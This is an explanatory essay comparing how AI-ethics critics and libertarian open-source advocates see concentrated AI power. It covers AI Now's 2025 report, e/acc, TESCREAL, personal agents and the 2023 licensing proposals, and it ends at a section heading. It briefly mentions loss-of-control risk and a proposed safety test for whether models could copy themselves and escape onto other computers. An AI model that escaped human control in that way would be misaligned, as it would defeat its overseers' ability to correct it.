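# Who would hold concentrated AI power: the AI-ethics left and the libertarian open-source camp compared

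## The two camps and the question that divides them

Researchers, unions, investors and politicians count concentration of power among the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Power concentration means that a small group gains control over AI, or uses AI to gain control over other people, in a way that others cannot check or undo. A company that owned most of the world's AI chips would have control over AI. An employer that uses AI to set the pace of work, or a government that uses it to watch its citizens, would have control over people. A company that leads a market for a few years does not meet the definition if rivals or courts can still undo its lead.

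Power concentration usually appears on lists of AI dangers as one item among several. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, sorts risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and puts power concentration under systemic risk. A concentration-first view ranks it above the other dangers. A misuse-first view instead gives priority to deliberate harm, such as a terrorist group using AI to help design a pathogen, and a loss-of-control-first view gives priority to AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and escape human control.

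The order matters because a remedy for one danger can worsen another. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how governments might try to prevent misuse through intense surveillance and by restricting AI to a trusted minority, and how the resulting concentration of power could prove irreversible.

Two political camps treat concentrated power as their main concern about AI but disagree about whom to fear. The AI-ethics camp includes left-critical researchers, unions and advocates, who see the danger in large technology companies and their owners. The libertarian camp includes open-source advocates, investors and accelerationists, who see it in the state and in firms that the state protects. Accelerationists think AI should develop as fast as possible with few restraints. Grey and Segerie describe systemic risks as threats that no single actor intended, whereas both camps think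 that somebody wants the power and is working to get it.

### Models, weights and licences

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training means running huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. This takes compute, which is the chips, data centres and cloud services needed to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 is ordinary in 2026.

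Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open weights, which anyone with suitable computers can download, run and modify. Publication is hard to reverse because copies spread. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that users can strip most safety measures from an open model and generally do.

Open-source AI is a fuller release that adds the training code, detailed information about the data, and the legal freedom to use, study, modify and share the system. People in the field still disagree about what qualifies. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a long-running dispute over whether training data counts as part of a system's "source". In everyday speech, and often in lobbying, "open source" also covers models whose makers released only the weights.

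In AI policy, licensing means requiring developers to get government permission before they train or release a model. This is different from a software licence, the legal terms that set out what users may do with a piece of software.

### A test for membership

Opposition to concentrated power is too common to show which camp someone belongs to. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, belongs to neither camp, yet she told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that AI progress could lead to extreme power concentration. A better test is whether someone would still oppose a measure that centralised control if it also reduced misuse.

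Suppose a law let only five inspected companies train frontier models, and that it halved the chance of an engineered pandemic without slowing research. Someone who ranks misuse first would probably accept the law. Someone who ranks concentration first would reject it, or at least hold out until people outside the five companies could check them. The example assumes a real benefit and no slowdown so that anyone who still objects does so because they rank concentration first, and not because they think the pandemic risk is invented or worry about delaying research.

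The camps disagree once the hypothetical specifies who holds control, and each camp's remedy is close to what the other fears. Many on the left would drop their objection if an accountable public agency held control, because they would see it as a check on private power. Many libertarians would tolerate a company that became equally dominant by selling a better product without state help.

### The AI-ethics camp

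The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation founded in 2017, supplies much of the camp's analysis of the industry. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West direct it, and Meredith Whittaker is its chief advisor. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that enforces competition and consumer-protection law, invited the institute's leaders to advise on AI. The institute's central claim, made in 2023 and taken up again in its 2025 report, is that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech".

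Two other organisations grew out of disputes involving Google. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until her ouster in late 2020. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do research free of what its *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) calls "Big Tech's pervasive influence". The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group under Barry Lynn, began as a team inside New America, a think tank partly funded by Google. New America severed ties with the team in 2017 amid a dispute over Google's influence. New America's president called the claim against it "absolutely false" and blamed Lynn's conduct as a colleague, according to Fortune (2017), while Google said it respected the independence of the groups it supports.

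The groups have different intellectual roots. Academic AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). DAIR belongs to that tradition, and its launch statement discusses discrimination at least as much as corporate power. Open Markets comes from antitrust. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record *Open Markets* (2019) credits the institute with leading the challenge to four decades of law and economics that had let corporate power build up. Its remedies follow from that history. The institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI as the leading corporations, and proposes to treat AI somewhat as governments once treated railroads, telephone networks and utilities.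 Providers would have to serve all customers on equal terms and make their systems work with other providers' systems.

Unions bring a third tradition and far more people. The AFL-CIO, the largest US labour federation, counts 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers. In October 2025 it launched a "Workers First Initiative on AI", warning about production quotas set by algorithms and about billionaire technology executives whom the White House had given a free hand. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders told a press conference in April 2026 that Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Ellison want to replace human workers. At the same event, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers said that "a handful of billionaires" want all the profits. The unions' remedy is collective bargaining. Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect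 workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief in a series with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, argues that workers need "countervailing power" and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement in their contracts.

Foundations pay for most of the research side. Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center and Open Society backed DAIR at its launch. Open Markets Institute's *Funders and Supporters* list from August 2021 includes the Knight, Hewlett and Kauffman foundations and the Omidyar Network. AI Now and Open Markets refuse corporate money, which rules out funding from today's AI companies, but some of the camp's funding still comes from technology fortunes. Hewlett's money came from Hewlett-Packard, Omidyar's from eBay and Kapor's from the software company Lotus.

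These groups know each other. The names the AI Now Institute lists with its 2025 report include Gebru, Lynn and people from civil-liberties, consumer and labour organisations. It is fair to call them a network, though not a party with a common programme.

### The libertarian camp

Money and political organisation on this side come mainly from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) uses "Little Tech" for start-ups, as opposed to the largest technology companies, and calls bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. It argues that a start-up that succeeds and becomes dominant then seeks regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they should restrain and keep newcomers out. According to the paper, this results in "government-enforced monopolies and cartels", followed by stagnation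 and decline. Matt Perault, who worked at Meta before joining the firm, gave Lawfare a less dramatic version of the argument, saying that the costs of complying with a rule affect small companies differently from large ones.

The agenda shares some ground with Open Markets. Andreessen and Horowitz describe incumbents that try "to strangle startup competition in the cradle", a complaint Barry Lynn could agree with. They also complain that regulators stop big companies from buying start-ups, but on that point antitrust advocates would side with the regulators. The firm has a clear interest in such deals, since selling a start-up to a larger company is one of the main ways a venture investor gets paid. The partners say they back politicians of either party according to their stance on Little Tech. Morrow and Mascorro, in a video for More Perfect Union, put the firm's political spending at $115.5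 million by May of the year they discuss. More Perfect Union is a hostile source, and it co-hosted an event on AI with AI Now in October 2026.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the camp's most ambitious theory. A Twitter user under the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, in a post quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum-computing engineer whose start-up, Extropic, develops chips for AI.

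*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text from July 2022, starts from physics. It argues that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive products of that tendency. It describes states and companies as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Its political argument draws on genetics. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, as the text states it, holds that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If societies work like populations, anything that makes companies and technologies more alike slows improvement, including heavy regulation. The text adds that planners never see enough of a chaotic system to steer it, and that a hierarchy cannot withstand corruption at its top.

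Of those items, only corruption at the top bears directly on power concentration; the rest concern growth and adaptation. The analogy between genes and markets is also weaker than it looks, because selection uses up variance. If the fittest company keeps winning customers, the market can end up with one company. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects more broadly to e/acc's "blind faith in markets" as a guide for technology.

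Older libertarian institutions gave these ideas a hearing. The Cato Institute and the Mercatus Center have argued for light regulation of technology since long before e/acc existed. *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), published in the libertarian Reason Foundation's magazine, Reason, presented Verdon's project as an effort to keep artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) beyond the control of any single corporation or government. That version of the idea is concentration-first. Open-source developers put the camp's ideas into practice, since a model that thousands of people have already downloaded is difficult for any government or company to take back.

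Relations between the camps are poor. Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists "tech ethics" among the things it condemns, as Prospect noted. Gebru helped coin the acronym TESCREAL for a group of Silicon Valley ideologies she regards as harmful.

### Where the labels fail

The camps are simplifications, and some people in them would reject the label. Many open-source developers are academics, hobbyists, or employees of companies that find it useful to give a model away, rather than libertarians. Some critics on the AI-ethics side support openness. CounterPunch's *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI* mentions, for example, that Open Markets wrote a report on the monopolisation of AI with the Mozilla Foundation, the open-source organisation behind the Firefox browser.

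Unions do not fit neatly into the two camps either. Bomey (2026) reports in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that the electrical workers and the plumbers have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on building data centres, while the Teamsters want human safety operators kept in autonomous trucks and taxis. Unions whose members build data centres have less reason to fear the companies that own them.

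The libertarian camp has a deeper membership problem. Effective accelerationists often argue that technological stagnation is a greater danger than uncontrolled progress, according to *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025). Anyone who holds that view strictly is stagnation-first and would have no grounds to object to the five-company law as long as research continued at full speed. *The Little Tech Agenda* is ambiguous on this, since it treats cartels as bad largely because they lead to decline. The camp's best-known figures also disagree with one another. In April 2026, Andreessen Horowitz published *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, on whether anyone can or should steer AI progress and on the risks of concentrated power.

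### Four questions for every case

Seven disputes between 2023 and 2026 test the two views. Each dispute raises the same four questions, and the camps' short answers are hypotheses that the cases can support or weaken.

| Question | AI-ethics camp | Libertarian camp |
|---|---|---|
| Who would hold the power? | A few large technology companies and their owners | The state, or a few firms that the state protects |
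| By what means? | Ownership of compute and data, lobbying against rules, and AI that manages workers | Licensing, compliance costs that only large firms can carry, and official pressure on disfavoured firms |
| Over whom? | Workers first, then the public and smaller businesses | Start-ups and independent developers first, then everyone who uses AI |
| What would disperse it? | Antitrust, utility-style regulation, collective bargaining | Open weights, competition from start-ups, few restraints |

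The two camps' answers overlap more than their rhetoric suggests. OpenAI is on Open Markets' list of dominant corporations, and it would also be an obvious recipient of any federal licence to build frontier models. Evidence that shows only that a large company has gained ground therefore fits both answers and does little to decide between them. Evidence about who can overrule whom is more useful. The AI-ethics answer becomes more plausible if companies tighten their control where government steps back, and can block or rewrite the rules it does make. The libertarian answer becomes more plausible if rules drive out small developers but not large ones, or if officials can punish a developer at will. What would disperse the power needs separate evidence, because a camp can be right about who holds it and still propose a remedy that fails.

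## AI Now's 2025 report: power in the hands of a few companies and their owners

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), published in June 2025, is the AI-ethics camp's fullest account of who would hold concentrated AI power. Its argument has three steps. A few companies own what large AI models require, and newcomers have to rent it from them. Employers and public agencies use the resulting systems on people who have no good way to contest a decision. The companies' owners then use their wealth to influence government, which protects their position. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

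### Why scale favours the largest companies

Around 2012, researchers noticed that algorithms they already had performed much better with more data and computing power. In her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and had spent more than a decade at Google, argued that this apparent scientific breakthrough came mostly from data and computers that a few companies had already gathered for their existing businesses. University researchers who wanted to keep up had to rent those computers or work with the companies that owned them, much as American scientists had depended on military money during the Cold War. That dependence makes it hard for researchers to criticise the companies. The AI Now Institute still cites the essay for its history of the field.

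Kak and Myers West extended the argument from research to the market in *Confronting Tech Power*, AI Now's 2023 report. They listed the largest companies' advantages as data, computing power, and governments' growing tendency to treat them as national assets. The 2025 report keeps all three and gives more weight to talent and to distribution, meaning the products through which a company reaches its customers. By its figures, large technology companies spent more than $180 billion on data centres in 2024, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend another $300 billion in 2025. Hardly any start-ups can raise that much, so most rent computing power instead.

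OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft is the best-known example. Microsoft supplied cloud services at a fraction of the usual price. In return, OpenAI committed to spend billions of dollars on those services and to share its future revenue. As of mid-2025, Microsoft's share was 20 percent. Anthropic has taken money and computing power from Google and Amazon. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, presents itself as an alternative to the largest cloud companies, but according to its financial documents, it was deep in debt and depended almost entirely on large customers such as Microsoft.

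Cheaper models would not necessarily end this dependence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to have found a cheaper way to build them. Its model was comparable to OpenAI's latest and had taken far less compute to train. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell nearly 17 percent in a day, while shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Brennan and colleagues take this as evidence of how much distribution matters, because if models become cheap, the money goes to whoever already has the customers. Google, for example, can put its Gemini model in front of everyone who uses its search engine, and a US court ruled in 2024 that Google holds an illegal monopoly in search.

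AI Now's theory is hard to refute because largely the same companies benefit whether compute is expensive or cheap. They gain from owning compute when it is expensive and from already having the customers when it is cheap. AI Now acknowledges this in the chapter's title, "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". The theory would still be wrong if a new company won customers directly and grew rich enough to make several cloud providers compete for its business. AI Now's account of OpenAI hints at that possibility. By 2025 OpenAI no longer had to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively, and its board could invoke a clause that cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology.

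Companies also compete over models. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, finds that prices have fallen and that companies have repeatedly taken the technical lead from one another. It also considers the structural risks to competition real. Both can be true because companies can compete fiercely over models for years while all renting from the same few cloud providers.

AI Now's own evidence on whether anyone could undo the cloud companies' position is fairly encouraging. Regulators stopped Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and Arm did well as an independent company. AI Now also counted the US antitrust cases against Google and Meta as "major legal wins". That was premature. Meta's trial was still under way, and Meta won it in November 2025. In September 2025, the judge in the Google search case declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots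 had begun to compete with search.

Courts and regulators can check these companies, though they often fail or choose not to. A company that a court could still break up does not hold concentrated power in the strict sense. AI Now therefore has to show that the companies have power over people as well as markets, and enough influence over government to keep it.

### AI used by us and AI used on us

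Brennan and colleagues describe AI as "predominantly used on us, not by us". They think people get a misleading picture of it because most meet it through a chatbot they choose to open. A chatbot user picks the tool, sees the answer and can ignore it, but a tenant whose landlord buys a screening report has no such choice, and neither does a claimant whose benefits office buys a fraud detector. The same software can be used by people or on them, depending on who chose it and whether the person affected can refuse it or appeal.

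Many of the examples involve public agencies. Michigan spent $47 million on an automated system to detect benefit fraud and used it to accuse more than 60,000 residents, but 70 percent of the system's findings were wrong. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a risk score to help decide whom to detain, and at several points set it never to recommend release. In private housing, The Markup and The New York Times examined hundreds of federal lawsuits against tenant-screening companies and found that people had lost homes over errors they never learned about. Employers who manage staff by algorithm are a similar case, and California's legislators have since fought over a bill to restrain them.

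The ICE case shows why AI Now does not expect better accuracy to solve the problem. An agency that wants to detain everybody can do so whether or not the score is accurate. The score makes the decision look objective and makes it harder for the detainee to find out who made it and on what grounds.

Outsiders have stopped some of these systems. The Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after its cameras had repeatedly flagged people of colour as security risks. In Lockport, New York, organisers and litigants defeated a facial-recognition system that a school district had bought to prevent shootings, although it could not detect one. These cases suggest that lawsuits and campaigns can check the power behind such systems. But AI Now's report argues that the public knows about such cases only because somebody worked out what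 had happened and managed to fight it, and that more often nobody finds out. This is plausible, especially where the software is secret, but there is no way to count undiscovered cases.

It is also unclear how much of this power belongs to technology companies. Michigan's government decided how to treat its claimants, and much of the software in use comes from small or obscure vendors. Brennan and colleagues anticipate this objection, admitting that their argument might sound like blaming a small business for a utility's monopoly because the business uses electricity.

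*Artificial Power* argues that small vendors are locked in to the large clouds. Palantir, which built ICE's case-management database, runs on Amazon's cloud. The consultancy Deloitte has a partnership with Google's, so when Deloitte next sells an AI system to a government, Gemini will be the easiest model to include. These examples show that cloud companies profit when institutions use AI on people and can steer which model an institution buys, but not that the cloud companies decide who loses a benefit or a home. The report really describes two sets of powerful actors, the companies that own the infrastructure and the institutions that use it, and the evidence of financial ties between them is better than the evidence that either controls the other.

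### The state as customer, subsidiser and partner

AI Now wants government to act against private power, but it describes government as mostly helping the companies at present.

It does so partly as a customer. In 2022, Palantir announced a five-year, $95.9 million contract to maintain ICE's database. Scale AI, a data company, has contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars to produce military AI models for the Pentagon, and a $20 million contract for the platform that will assess how accurate such models are. New York City built a chatbot with Microsoft's AI, which told one resident that an employer may legally fire someone for filing a sexual harassment complaint. When the city tried to find out what data the AI was trained on, Microsoft said this was proprietary, and such secrecy makes it harder for governments to regulate the companies they buy from.

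Subsidies are larger and get less attention. At least 32 US states offer tax breaks for data centres. Indiana exempts them from sales tax on their energy for up to fifty years, while residents pay 7 percent. A local utility estimates that a 1,000-megawatt data centre would spend $492.6 million a year on electricity, so the exemption for one such site costs the state about $34 million a year, or more than $1.7 billion over fifty years. AI Now thinks states give this money away too easily, because few places suit a large data centre. The Microsoft executive in charge of choosing sites told The New York Times that he could not think of a decision that tax incentives had determined.

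The US government also treats the companies as partners in a contest with China, and did so before Donald Trump returned to office. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and tried to make it easier to build data centres, while setting some conditions on the industry's conduct. Trump kept the goal but removed the conditions. The companies also moved closer to the state. OpenAI changed its rules to allow military use, and in February 2025 Google dropped its long-standing ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance.

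Some owners and investors have entered government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House's "AI czar". Elon Musk ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose staff obtained tax and Social Security records and got access to confidential files from enforcement agencies, including investigations of companies that compete with Musk's own. This is the report's strongest evidence that private wealth can bring government power, since no court or voter had approved the arrangement in advance.

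In January 2025, Virginia legislators from both parties introduced several bills to protect residents from the costs of data centres. A political committee connected to the industry's lobby gave state lawmakers more than $100,000. All but one of the bills failed, and the governor vetoed the remaining one, which would only have allowed assessments of the effects on water and farmland. The sum is small enough to suggest that legislators also had other reasons for rejecting the bills, such as wanting the investment.

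Libertarians could accept much of this. Brennan and colleagues write of a market in which American dominance is "guaranteed by the government", which is close to what Andreessen and Horowitz say about government-enforced monopolies and cartels. The camps differ over who is in charge. AI Now holds that the companies use the state, but some of its evidence shows the state exerting power over the companies. Brennan and colleagues describe Trump's antitrust policy as largely a tool against firms he regards as adversaries. They also note that limits on chip exports closed off a huge market and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy, and that companies have given in to the administration's political demands.

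AI Now also has a fair point about the libertarian open-source camp. Andreessen Horowitz warns against government, but its "American Dynamism" practice invests in defence, aerospace and public safety, where the government is often the main customer.

### The TESCREAL argument

Commercial interest explains much of what the companies do, but the AI-ethics camp thinks ideology also drives their leaders. AI Now makes this argument about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. If AGI will soon solve climate change, its builders can defend almost any harm they cause now. Brennan and colleagues report that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has defended the emissions of data centres this way. They think warnings of human extinction have a similar effect, because a technology that could end the world sounds powerful, and therefore worth funding and keeping out of China's hands.

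Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further back in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology. Extropians, singularitarians and cosmists have more ambitious versions of that hope, in which people merge with machines, create superhuman intelligence or spread through space. Rationalism here means an online community around the website LessWrong, which did much to start research on AI safety. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Longtermists give great moral weight to the very distant future.

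Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and origins. They trace the movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, partly through Julian Huxley, a president of Britain's Eugenics Society who popularised the word "transhumanism". In their view, the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence survives among those building AGI, along with the racism and ableism that went with it.

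Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers can test a system with a defined purpose, such as translation, against that purpose, but they cannot do this for a system that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can check a promise of "safe AGI". Gebru and Torres conclude that the pursuit of AGI centralises power while talk of benefiting humanity helps companies avoid accountability. They urge researchers to return to well-defined tasks.

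James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh answered an earlier version of the critique in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They objected that the label presents a varied set of thinkers as a single plot, and that it ignores the left-wing strand of transhumanism, to which Hughes belongs. The first objection has some merit. Many effective altruists and rationalists want to slow or stop work on AGI, and effective accelerationists chose a name that mocks them. Torres thinks the two sides want much the same future and disagree about how dangerous it is to get there.

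The engineering argument matters more than the ideology's origins to the question of who would hold power. Knowing where a belief came from doesn't help identify who controls a data centre, and an executive with no interest in immortality would still want to dominate a profitable market. Brennan and colleagues mention that Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, which suggests that even the ideology's most ambitious term had a fairly ordinary commercial use. Ideology may explain why some founders and funders accept years of losses, but the argument about scale, clouds and distribution doesn't depend on it.

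### The bubble claim and the revenues of 2026

*Artificial Power* argues that the AI industry is a bubble with no consistent revenue stream, and that "no profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon." It reports that OpenAI had lost $5 billion while investors valued it at $300 billion, and that Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. It also considers OpenAI unlikely to make money from ChatGPT's large user base.

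Customers have since paid far more than this implied. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate predictions, had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026.

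AI Now's doubts about the technology have held up no better. Its 2025 report dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, as one of several tests that measure only a narrow ability to answer closed questions. According to Todd, models reached 94 percent on it by September 2026. People also spend $100 billion a year on AI systems, which they would not do if the systems failed at basic tasks.

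Annualised revenue is a company's recent sales projected over a full year. A company can have high revenue and still lose money. Todd's figure therefore refutes the claim about revenue and makes it hard to believe that no profitable uses exist, but it does not settle whether AI is a bubble. In a bubble, investors pay more than the eventual returns can justify. Nineteenth-century railways carried passengers and freight, and many still went bankrupt. Spending on data centres has been so large that even very fast revenue growth might not repay it.

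Most of AI Now's conclusions do not need a crash, or even a weak market:

| Conclusion | Does it depend on a bubble? |
|---|---|
| Cloud owners gain whenever other companies build on AI | No. More paying users mean more demand for their computers |
| People cannot contest decisions that institutions make with AI | No. The complaint applies to accurate systems too |
| Subsidies protect companies from their own bad bets | Largely. If the bets pay off, the subsidy is a gift to profitable companies |
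| Households will pay for power plants that data centres never use | Yes. Demand has to fall short of the forecasts |
| The industry's power is fragile | Yes. It assumes that the money will run out |

Households can lose out whether or not demand for AI holds up. Utilities may recover the cost of unused power plants from their other customers if demand collapses, and data centres compete with households for electricity if it doesn't. Brennan and colleagues attribute six rate increases in Georgia in less than two years to data centres, and report that these raised ordinary bills by 37 percent.

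The claim that matters most for AI Now's politics is that the industry's power is "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption", because it makes AI Now more confident that this power can be dispersed. Its plan is to campaign locally against data centres, strengthen unions, strictly limit the most harmful uses, and reject large-scale AI as the industry now pursues it. Protests in Chile and the Netherlands did lead to pauses in data-centre construction. But the failed forecast makes the concentration of power that AI Now describes more worrying and gives us less reason to share its optimism, since it is harder to persuade people to reject something they pay for, and owners with larger revenues have more to spend on politics.

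An AI crash would hurt investors and perhaps taxpayers, but it would not necessarily spread power more widely. AI Now argued in 2025 that the largest companies could survive one because they can cancel leases and use many of their data centres for other work. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, draws a similar warning from the history of railroads in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026). He thinks dominant companies could absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first.

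The larger uncertainty is what kind of market AI will become. In *Who Wins AI?* (2026), Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, considers this unsettled and builds four scenarios based on whether models become interchangeable and whether they stay expensive to build. If models stay distinct and expensive, large technology companies dominate. If they become interchangeable but stay expensive, AI resembles crude oil, a market for companies of Exxon's size. If they become cheap and interchangeable, AI resembles generic drugs, with many suppliers. If they become cheap but stay distinct, many companies each lead in a speciality. AI Now would probably object that even if models were cheap, Google and Microsoft would still control access to customers. That objection has become central to the camp's case in 2026.

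### The case restated for AI agents

Since the middle of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents, AI systems that can shop, book travel or deal with public services on a user's behalf. Agents complicate the distinction between AI used by us and AI used on us, because a person can choose an agent that then favours somebody else. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, published by the Open Markets Institute in June, Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent is working for a corporation.

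In November the Open Markets Institute published a longer analysis, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*. Colville (2026) summarises its argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. The companies hope that people will use one assistant in place of dozens of apps and websites. Whoever controls that assistant could charge merchants high commissions, steer purchases towards advertisers, help sellers set individual prices using its data about each customer, and influence which news people see. Colville worries most about coercion, because a company that stands between people and essential services could use that position for political ends.

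The existing giants have an advantage here because an agent is more useful when it connects to a person's email, calendar and phone. Colville lists 29 products that Google can tie to its assistant and 18 that Microsoft can tie to Copilot. He argues that competition restrains abuse where users can easily move to another agent, and that the risks become severe only if one or a few companies lock people in.

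Colville's argument is more careful than AI Now's was in 2025. Brennan and colleagues described OpenAI's first browsing agent as largely unsuccessful and saw little public demand for such products. Colville is excited by the prospect of agents for everyone, and worries about monopoly because he expects people to use them. His argument does not depend on the technology failing or investors losing their money.

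France's competition authority warned in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic control more than 84 percent of the agent sector, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026). This is some evidence of concentration, but it only partly supports the claim that the gatekeepers are the same as before, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not build their positions on a search engine or a phone operating system. KGI's *Agentic Information Future*, a research programme at Georgetown University, raises the prospect that agents will disrupt or replace search and social media as the main gatekeepers of information.

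AI Now responds by examining the cloud infrastructure that the agents run on. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, a series published with the institute, apply the argument to Europe. They say that even when European AI companies succeed, much of the value flows to American AI labs and then to the cloud companies, which both supply Europe and compete with it. One of their examples is Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. They doubt that subsidies and lighter regulation will help, because successful start-ups in such a market tend to partner with one of the giants or be bought by one.

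Regulators have begun to look at the same places. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports investigations on both sides of the Atlantic into monopoly risks in key parts of the industry. The European Union's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on large platforms that it calls gatekeepers. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, cited a Bloomberg report that the EU planned to add Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds to the list, though the decision was still a draft in October. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* notes that the European Commission has decided against extending the act to generative AI services. It calls for neutrality rules for AI models, because a start-up that builds an app on another company's model may have to compete with that company's own app, and the company can cut off its access to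 the model.

The Open Markets Institute prefers to separate businesses from one another. Its *Right of Way* extends the argument to self-driving taxis and calls for breaking up Waymo and Google Maps. *The Corner Newsletter* (2026), also from the institute, rejects as "fundamentally unworkable" a proposal that the government take equity stakes in AI corporations. There is good reason to be wary of the proposal, since a government that owns shares in a dominant company profits from its dominance. Libertarians would also object to this arrangement. Their fear of an alliance between the state and a few large firms shaped their response when AI companies began asking for licences in 2023.

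## The 2023 proposals to license frontier AI: power in the hands of a state-protected cartel

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Two months later 24 researchers, several of them employed by AI companies, described in more detail how licensing might work. Congress has not passed a licensing law, but the idea became the libertarian camp's clearest example of how a state could hand control of AI to a few companies.

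### What Altman and the researchers proposed

Crowell's *Overview of the First U.S. Senate Hearing on the Oversight of A.I* records that Altman wanted Congress to create a new licensing agency. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman gave three. The agency would license any project above a certain capability level and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

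Senators of both parties supported a federal AI regulator, including Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Durbin, a Democrat, could not recall large corporations ever pleading with the committee to regulate them, The Verge reported. Altman said that licences were for more powerful future systems, not the models of 2023. He also said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, although they would still have to "comply with things".

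In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues treated licensing as the strictest of several options. The group included people from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They counted a model as frontier only if it could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They did not think the models then in use were that dangerous, but thought regulators should assume the next generation might be.

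"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, gives three reasons for regulating models before somebody misuses one. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a widely available model, and models spread quickly. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

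The mildest option was voluntary certification. A stricter one was a supervisory authority that could investigate developers and fine them for breaking safety standards. Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission first. A licence to deploy a model would resemble drug approval, which requires testing before sale. A licence to develop one would apply before training, because a powerful model can be stolen or used internally even if it is never released. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its weights from theft and assess the risks of a training run before starting it.

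Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other rules seemed inadequate, and that applying it to the AI systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. But their safety standards would have restricted the release of open weights. Developers would need to be able to withdraw a model quickly, which they cannot do once other people have copies, so the most capable models might have to stay closed until release looked safe.

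### Baptists, bootleggers and regulatory capture

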